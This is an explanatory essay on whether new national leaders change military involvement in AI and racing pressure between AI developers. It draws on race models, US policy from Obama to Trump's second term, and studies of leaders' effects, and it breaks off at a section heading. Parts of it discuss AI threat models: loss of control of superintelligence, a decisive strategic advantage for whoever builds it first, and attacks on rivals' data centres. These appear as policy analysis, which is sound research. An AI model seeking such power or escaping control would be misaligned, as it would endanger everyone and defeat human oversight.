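# Do changes in national leadership alter military and racing pressures on advanced AI?

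## The question and the background it needs

Advanced AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems and their successors, comes mostly from private companies in the United States and China. Government defence budgets, regulation, chip export controls and diplomacy affect how fast those companies work and how closely they work with armed forces. A change of leadership, meaning a new head of government or a new party in control of the executive or the legislature, can alter any of these policies. People disagree about how much such changes affect the chance that a military will build or control advanced AI, and how much they affect racing pressure, meaning any incentive to develop AI faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first.

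An early version of the disagreement took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time. Shortly after the US elections of November 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans kept Congress, one commenter in a thread called *What does Trump mean for EA* listed probabilities they had revised because of the results. They now thought it more likely that a military would create AI, that there would be an AI arms race, and that someone would create AI within twenty years.

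When someone asked why, the commenter gave two reasons in two sentences, so the intermediate steps below are a reconstruction. In the first argument, a new president raises defence spending, and some of the increase reaches people trying to create AI. They succeed sooner, and a military is more likely to own the result because the money came from the defence establishment. In the second, international cooperation weakens and other countries expect less restraint from Washington, so they speed up their own AI work and an arms race follows.

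Haydn Belfield's *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2016), a longer post on the same forum, explained how a president could affect arms races through other countries' reactions. It argued that other countries can make plans and commitments when a president is predictable, but pull back and look to their own defence when he isn't, and that the extra tension raises the risk of arms races in emerging technologies. Belfield also considered whether a dealmaking president with little interest in other governments' human rights records might reduce tension by settling with Russia and China. He didn't find this persuasive, because Trump's business record included breaking deals as well as making them, but it means that even whether such a president would raise or lower tension was open to argument.

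The second commenter in the thread was sceptical, writing that the armed forces spent very little on AI and nothing on the most advanced work. The government work that mattered was at DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and in any programs hidden from public view. Most development happened in technology companies and universities, which the new administration would probably hurt. When the first commenter pointed to a campaign promise on cyber warfare, the second replied that cyber teams and AI teams barely overlapped. The second commenter thought a change of leadership would probably change nothing, because AI was a tiny part of the budget and many layers of allocation separated it from the top.

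The president proposes a total defense budget, Congress votes its own version, the Defense Department divides the money among services and agencies, each agency divides its share among offices, and someone in one of those offices picks the AI projects. At every step, a person with other priorities can keep a change from reaching those projects.

This is a good argument against the first chain but not the second, since a new president can alarm a foreign government whatever DARPA spends. The argument also depends on AI being small, as it was in 2016. Once a president signs orders specifically about AI, the layers no longer stand in the way. Another participant had already pointed out a way around them, noting that the investor Peter Thiel, whom the participant described as a big supporter of AI safety, was about to advise Trump on technology. Nobody gave numerical estimates, so the exchange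 is hard to score.

### Four outcomes that people run together

The first commenter listed a military creating AI and an AI arms race separately, but later debate often conflates them with each other and with two other outcomes.

A military can build advanced AI itself. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) separates commercial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches competent people at most cognitive tasks) from a state-grade kind, whose development follows missions and geopolitical events instead of the market. A defence ministry might want such a system for its own purposes even if it had no close rival to race, and no company would need to take part.

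A military can also control a system that a company built, through contract terms, legal compulsion or seizure. It can do this without having its own laboratory or facing a rival. Some of the necessary legal powers already exist. In 2023 the Biden administration invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of advanced AI share safety test results with the government. This reporting requirement falls far short of control, but it shows that a defence law can be applied to AI companies.

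Companies can race each other without any government pushing them. *High vs. Low AGI* describes commercial development as responding to market signals and quarterly earnings. OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry and neither company had any contact with the military.

States can race each other too, and this outcome needs the tightest definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others primarily drives its decisions about AI development. Wanting a strong AI industry isn't enough. A state could race in this sense through a single national project, with no competition left between its companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI. States could also race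 only in weapons, for example by competing over targeting software for years without building a general-purpose system. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

A race between states can also be one-sided. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American belief that a race is already under way. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

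The four should be kept separate because one decision can push them in opposite directions. A president who merged the leading American companies into a defence programme would bring military control close to its maximum and end the domestic commercial race. China's likely response would need to be assessed separately.

### Who builds advanced AI, and who can give orders about it

Almost all advanced AI comes from industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities one, and collaborations between the two another five. The United States accounted for 50, China for 30 and South Korea, in third place, for five. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, and no armed force appears among the leading organisations. Epoch picks the models by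 hand, and a secret one would not be on the list. However, spending figures also suggest that industry dominates. Stanford HAI puts US public contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025. Those figures measure different things, and procurement records are a poor guide to classified work, but private investment in one year was about fourteen times the public total for twelve, so the public figure could be much too low and still be smaller.

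A US president acting alone can direct federal agencies by executive order, cancel a predecessor's orders, tighten or loosen controls on chip exports, negotiate with other leaders, and ask companies for voluntary promises. Agencies can also use existing law against AI companies, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it opened the consumer-protection investigation that Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes. An administration can put more pressure on companies than these formal powers suggest. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the current administration's framework for AI models a de facto licensing system, and the administration had still not published the framework in October 2026.

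A president needs Congress to pass new statutes or approve new money. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no obligation on private parties and that only Congress can change the legal definition. The administration's attempts to override state AI laws are a more serious case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), they include an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

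Before the 2024 election, Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that AI policy was especially exposed to a change of president because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and policy rested on executive authority. Without such a law, a president has wide freedom to set policy, and the next president can undo it. Control of Congress is also about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections, and that the new House is due to choose its speaker in January.

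### The security dilemma

Much of the worry about states racing rests on an idea from international relations. States have no authority above them to enforce agreements, so each looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard treatment, illustrates this with navies. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon.

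Jervis treats the situation as a game in which each side either cooperates or defects. Cooperation becomes more likely when it brings large gains, when mutual hostility does great harm, when a side gains little by exploiting the other's restraint and loses little if the other exploits its own, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Fear of being exploited influences the choice most. Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, in which case a state that held back while a rival pressed on could hardly lose more. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how advanced the other is.

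Individual leaders matter in Jervis's account in two ways. First, governments cannot bind their successors. Since "new leaders can come to power", a rival cannot fully rely on today's promises. Second, leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. They differ in how much they would sacrifice for a little more security and in how threatening they find the same opponent.

### US administrations since 2009

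- January 2009 to January 2017, Barack Obama (Democrat): interest in AI's benefits and risks, with a report on its safe development near the end.
- January 2017 to January 2021, Donald Trump (Republican): promotion of AI at home, and restrictions on technology sales to Chinese firms.
- January 2021 to January 2025, Joe Biden (Democrat): promotion with more weight on risk, tighter chip controls, and talks with China about AI safety.
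- Since January 2025, Donald Trump (Republican): AI as a race to win and regulation as an obstacle, with voluntary safety checks added in 2026.

According to Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Biden administration saw AI as a race the country could lead without necessarily winning, while the Trump administration sees it as one the country can and should win. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance". Still, Werbach finds that the two administrations have more in common on substance than their rhetoric suggests.

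Summarizing each president's policy in one line is crude, especially for Trump, whose policy appears to have changed direction during his current term. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats the order as a sharp turn. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) ties the order to the cybersecurity risks of new models, but finds the White House apparently moving in the opposite direction by late September, with a voluntary accord that Trump described as "self-policing".

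### Three rival explanations

If leaders drive military and racing pressures, those pressures should shift toward a new leader's known views when power changes hands, and shift less in countries that keep the same leader. China is the obvious comparison because Xi Jinping was in charge throughout the last three of those administrations. The 2016 thread contained a warning about this kind of inference. One participant thought that people should have made any large change in their beliefs about the world before the vote. Another agreed about public attitudes but answered that the election had itself changed other things, including international cooperation. Both can be right, in which case a new leader partly causes the shift in pressures and partly reflects changes that came earlier.

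If rivalry between states drives policy, any president facing the same China would do roughly the same things, whatever they said while campaigning. Chip controls fit this prediction. According to Brookings, they became a core part of China policy under Trump and grew much stricter under Biden, even though Biden disagreed with Trump on most other issues.

The third possible explanation is commercial competition. If it is right, the pressures should follow products and investment. Of the 298 AI-related bills that Brookings counted in Congress from 2017 to mid-2024, members introduced 183 after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release came in the middle of a presidential term, so a change of president does not explain the increase.

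The last two explanations are hard to distinguish, because companies and their allies can borrow the language of national rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American policymakers cite a race with China as a reason for light regulation at home. One of them, Senator Ted Cruz, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to saddle developers with European-style rules. A firm that dislikes regulation has reason to say the same whether or not it worries about China. Timing adds to the difficulty, because Trump returned to office in January 2025, in a year of enormous private spending on AI and with chip controls on China already in force. A faster race after that date would therefore fit all three explanations.

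## How government choices enter a developer's decision to race

A hostile president, a close rival and a large commercial reward can each make a developer hurry, and the results look much the same from outside. Mathematical models of AI races help separate these influences because they represent each as a variable that can change while the others stay fixed. The models are crude, and nobody has measured most of their variables, but they show that two policies of the same government can work against each other. People can easily miss this if they only describe a president as "hawkish."

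*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change during the race, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

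Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out the possibility that teams hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### Two developers who know where they stand

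Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s. The follower then compares two options:

- To overtake, it has to take less care than the leader by slightly more than D. Its own safety drops to just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff, because it values success at 1.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

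The follower gives up on overtaking when s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, using Δ instead of D for the lead.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, but it would gain nothing because letting the leader win also gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

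| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of enmity to the lead, so halving enmity lowers it as much as doubling the lead. The last row could describe a government whose hostile speeches double enmity while its chip controls double the lead, leaving the chance of disaster unchanged. The controls may also raise enmity themselves, since a country that loses access to chips has a new reason to fear the country that cut it off. If controls doubled the lead to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would still fall, from 0.6 to about 0.47. In this model, controls raise the chance of disaster only if enmity grows by a larger proportion than the lead does.

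Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's, because the leader prefers winning at a safety level of D/e to losing, however it feels about its rival. So if an American developer is ahead and a Chinese one is second, American fear of China has no direct effect on safety in this version of the model. The relevant enmity is how much the Chinese developer, or the officials above it, would mind an American victory. An American president's talk of dominance therefore affects safety through how people in Beijing interpret it.

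Enmity also has to be measured between the developers who are racing each other. If the two front runners are both American companies, e is how much each would mind losing to the other, so a president's view of China doesn't affect it unless the president changes what the winner or loser can expect at home.

### What a government can change

A change of leadership can affect several quantities in these models, though some depend on more than a president's decision. The penalties and prize rows below come from later extensions of the 2013 model.

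| Quantity | Ways to change it | Can a US president act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Threats or reassurance, joint projects | Largely |
| Lead | Chip controls, protection of research from theft | Largely |
| Information about rivals | Disclosure rules, intelligence, inspections | Partly, under existing law |
| Number of developers | Competition policy, a merged national project | Partly, but a large project needs money from Congress |
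| Penalty for carelessness | Fines, liability, binding limits | Mostly not, beyond existing law |
| Prize for coming first | Government contracts, subsidies | Within money that Congress has approved |

A president has the most control over enmity and the lead, but changes in these two can cancel each other out. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) also considers how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The paper says little can be done about this because it depends largely on the technology, but suggests steering research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains a team little.

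### Information and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. If no team knows even its own capability, every team picks the same safety, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Putting maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

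| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. Either of these last two cases can be the more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 0.67 if capabilities are public and 0.78 if they are private.

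Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, but they can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. At enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge.

The result on information would be a problem for any government that wants developers to disclose their progress, but it depends on teams choosing once and never revising their choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily in the background. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits,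 and the risk grows the further above it that firm is. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

If the danger is low, both firms race. If it's high, they pace themselves, and the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government could have a large effect in this middle range without changing the firms' costs, by giving each firm reason to expect restraint from the other. Faster safety research also helps, but the firms can still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

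Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, as when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can react. This is the opposite of the 2013 result, where teams choose only once and use information just to decide how many corners to cut. A firm gains less from speeding up if its rivals can see it and respond. Real development takes years and companies adjust as they go, so the 2026 model is probably the better guide, and disclosure rules look more helpful than they did in 2013. The exception would be a secret sprint near the end, when nobody has time to respond.

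### Rules, penalties and subsidies

The 2013 model does not include a government. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a parameter for a regulator. One simple version makes the winner pay a fine of f(1 − s), which grows as the winner's safety level, s, falls. If the fine applies to both teams, the follower gains less by overtaking recklessly, and the leader's safety becomes (D + f + fD)/(e + f). With a lead (D) of 0.2, enmity (e) of 0.5 and f of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.53.

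If the same fine applies only to the leader, nothing improves. The leader was already taking as much care as it could without being overtaken, and with a fine this size it still prefers to win. A federal rule would therefore help if the nearest follower were another American company, but might do nothing if it were a Chinese one. This partly supports the complaint that rules at home are pointless while China races, but only when the nearest follower is Chinese.

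Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a more detailed model and gets a less bleak result for one-sided restraint. Three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Gan takes the starting figures of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

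A company in this model slows down by another month only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. For a racing company the delay has to remove at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is how much they discount the future each month, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The baseline figure is 0.083 a month, of which the prize accounts for 0.075. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody, the figure is only 0.0025, because the companies count all the danger they create and can't gain on one another. They would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

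If one company alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. When Gan instead raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies put more of what remains into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan concludes that September's White House accord, which has audits but no limit on speed, would not slow the race in this model.

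As in 2013, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms moves resources toward speed. Halving the prize's share of the total, with everything else fixed, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A government that promised its largest AI contract to whichever company got there first would increase the prize and therefore the risk, even if it never mentioned China.

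The sizes of these effects depend on the scenario. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. Quoting the percentages as forecasts would be a mistake.

Governments can also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear some of the cost when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among these businesses generally raises investment in safety. Audits and fines raise it further at no cost to the regulator, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money, so a new US president may find it easier to remove audits than to persuade Congress to fund subsidies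 in their place.

### When the players are states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams in the 2013 model with two states. Each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing is assumed to have a 15% chance of losing control of it. In the 2013 model, a disaster could never be worse than losing to a hated rival. The 2026 paper removes that limit by valuing a safe win at 1 and a loss of control at −C, where C can be arbitrarily large.

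The paper's formulas give thresholds for C. When two states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale), both race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so anything that makes losing less frightening makes a pause easier to reach.

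A lead has mixed effects. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it's willing to pause whenever the other does. But the state behind now keeps racing unless C is above about 3.6, because it has little chance of winning if both hold back and so prefers to gamble. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. In the 2013 model, a longer lead simply increased safety. In this model, chip controls that widened an American lead could make Washington more willing to stop and Beijing less willing.

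The C in these formulas is the value a government believes, so a new leader with a different estimate can directly change the outcome. But a change in one leader's estimate is often not enough, because each state's thresholds depend on its own estimate of C. If two states are level and one leader's estimate rises from 1 to 2 while the other's stays at 1, the second state still races, and the first races in response.

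Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence predates the 2025 change of US administration. Their model depends on the government's estimate of the harm, which can fall when an election brings in a less worried government, even if public worry keeps rising.

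States can also sabotage their rivals, an option that companies mostly lack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a country can build up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, or damage its adversary's through cyberattacks, economic coercion or strikes on data centres. Its model consists of cause-and-effect diagrams, with no payoffs to calculate. In terms of the 2013 model, sabotage widens the lead and very likely raises enmity.

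### What the models leave out

None of the game-theoretic models treats the armed forces as a separate player, so the models are of some use for understanding racing pressure but almost none for predicting whether a military will build or control the winning system. A military project might accept a different level of risk, or continue after the commercial reason to race had gone.

The models also share the assumption that taking more care slows development. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world. To the extent that's true, a team can't get ahead by skimping on those kinds, and the formula D/e overstates the danger. Most of the models leave out what happens after somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might keep going and build its own superintelligence, and risk losing control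 of it.

Some simplifications differ between models. Armstrong and colleagues list several in theirs, including equal enmity and perfect knowledge of each team's safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China as one between two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part.

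The most serious omission for a study of leadership change is domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor and list this as a limitation. They note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, so a governing party may prefer a policy that helps it now over one that serves the country later. None of the models here includes elections or a treaty partner's uncertainty about who will be in office when the treaty becomes binding.

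### The case for racing

Models can show how much danger a race creates, but a government may accept that danger if it thinks losing is worse. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs this position before arguing against it. The position assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to take control over everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some other country is racing or is likely to.

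The paper gives each country a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the real situation, appeals for restraint won't work without some way to enforce it.

Supporters of racing also defend it on safety grounds. They argue that researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, and that such systems could do part of the research, in which case slowing down would also delay the solution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety when development became most dangerous. The 2013 model partly supports him, since a longer lead allows the front runner to take more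 care.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the government in charge wants to use its lead that way. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would act as its makers intend. In the 2013 model, the leader always uses its lead for safety because it knows a disaster would leave it with nothing. A government that doubts the danger lacks that reason, so two presidents with the same lead could use it differently.

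### The case against

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this is why nobody should race for it. If an American system could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was ready. If spies could steal the research, China would keep up. A system that pulled ahead of every rival would probably have to improve very quickly, which is when keeping control is hardest. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

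Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the attack would happen, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country seems likely to go to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one in nine. This threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, p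 would have to be above one half. A new leader whose promises are hard to believe undermines restraint in either case, but much more in the second.

*Against racing to AGI* arrives at a similar position by revising the prisoner's dilemma. The paper lowers the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race raises several risks, including war, misuse and loss of control. Solving alignment would remove only one of these risks. A race would also waste much of the safety research that its supporters count on, because a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

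The paper then lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may never arrive. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and that's hard if they can steal its models. In 2025 the paper rated AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out a determined state.

After these two changes, racing and holding back both score 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A cautious government looking only at these numbers would still race. The paper's argument therefore depends on its further claims that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that a country has other ways to influence its rival, such as agreements with inspections or threats of sabotage. The paper cautions that sabotage could escalate and wouldn't stop improvements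 in algorithms.

The case against racing also has a gap, because critics of racing mostly attack the hope of a decisive advantage. A government could want better AI than its rivals for ordinary military or economic reasons, as it wants better aircraft, without expecting to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that seeking a general technological lead need not mean racing to superintelligence. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since the same companies and chips would serve both, and a foreign government can't easily tell which one its rival is pursuing.

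Much then depends on whether the rival is already racing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Rendall and colleagues cited low government investment in the most advanced systems and researchers still moving between countries as signs that no full race was under way. They added that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it, and that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't fit a consistent policy of racing.

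Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government's beliefs about its rival can determine whether it races. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back. If they consider Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, they will build it, but they would wait if they put China's chance at 5%. A new president may have a different estimate even though nothing in China has changed. If Chinese leaders respond to an American race by racing too, a president who started with the 5% estimate and raced anyway could soon find that the chance has risen to 20%.

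## What past leaders and weapons programmes show

Researchers can use race models to calculate what happens when a new president sees a rival as more or less dangerous than the last president did. In doing so, they assume that a president's estimate of the danger decides what the country does. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether it does.

*Man, the State, and War* (Waltz, 1959) sorts explanations of war into three "images": human behaviour, the internal structure of states, and the international system. It treats the system as the framework within which states act, which implies that a country facing a strong rival will arm itself whoever is in office, even if neither state has bad intentions. Other scholars accept that individual leaders sometimes matter but doubt anyone can generalize about them. Byman and Pollack, who defended the study of leaders in *International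 Security* (2001), summed up this objection as the view that individuals are too individualistic.

Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma included a role for leaders' fears, spent much of his career studying how leaders see the world. They can see the same threat differently. Churchill warned of German aggression soon after Hitler took power, while Chamberlain didn't reach similar conclusions until March 1939. But in a 2013 essay, "Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?", which Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo describe in their part of Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Jervis questioned how much differences between leaders matter. After reviewing the US presidents since the end of the Cold War, he concluded that nobody could clearly infer that differences between them explain much of American foreign policy. Historians can't test, for example, whether Kennedy would have sent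 combat troops to Vietnam, as Johnson did.

Leaders probably make little difference in an emergency with only one sensible response. Good Authority, a political science site, borrows a phrase from Jervis: when the room is on fire, everybody runs. Leaders also make little difference to routine business. They have the most influence when several responses look reasonable. This is often true of decisions about new weapons, because nobody yet knows what the weapon can do or how far a rival has got with it.

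### The selection problem

The conditions that bring a leader to power often also cause changes that people later credit to the leader. Suppose a rival tests a new missile, frightened voters elect the candidate who promises more weapons, and military spending rises. Comparing spending before and after the election would attribute the whole increase to the new president, even if the losing candidate would have done much the same.

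American military spending shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It fell after Eisenhower replaced a Democrat in 1953 and after Nixon did in 1969. Both men took over during unpopular wars that had helped them win, and spending fell as those wars wound down, but the comparison makes their party, the Republicans, look like the party of smaller military budgets. The increase that people associate with Reagan, another Republican, began under his Democratic predecessor, Jimmy Carter, and gained support after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

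### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because such deaths can happen at any point in the economic cycle. They confirmed that earlier growth didn't predict these deaths. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000. For the 57 deaths with usable figures, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

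"Do Leaders Matter?", a study of national leaders who died in office, estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change was close to zero. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate rose to 2.1 points across 29 leaders' deaths. The 22 leaders' deaths in democracies produced no detectable change. The democratic result is weaker evidence about elections than it seems, because the test can only detect differences between a leader and the successor. When a democratic leader dies, the successor usually comes from the same party, as Harry Truman did when he replaced Franklin Roosevelt. An election can instead bring in an opponent who campaigned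 against the leader's policies.

Jones and Olken also looked at whether policy changed after leaders died. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in security policy, which they measured by scoring armed conflict from 0 to 3. Conflicts are rare enough that the study could have missed a real effect. Their closest measure of military spending was government consumption, a broad category that includes it. One statistical test showed substantial changes in government consumption, especially after autocrats died, but another showed weak changes at best, so they didn't claim an effect.

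In a second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken compared leaders who survived assassination attempts with leaders who were killed. The comparison works if luck decides who survives. In 1939, for example, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts since 1875, of which 59 succeeded, and focused on the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon.

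Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions. Whether an attempt succeeded didn't affect whether new wars began, but successful assassinations apparently intensified smaller conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large ones. This suggests that a leader has more influence over how a country fights than over whether it starts fighting, though the evidence doesn't cover what weapons countries built.

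### Former rebels and the bomb

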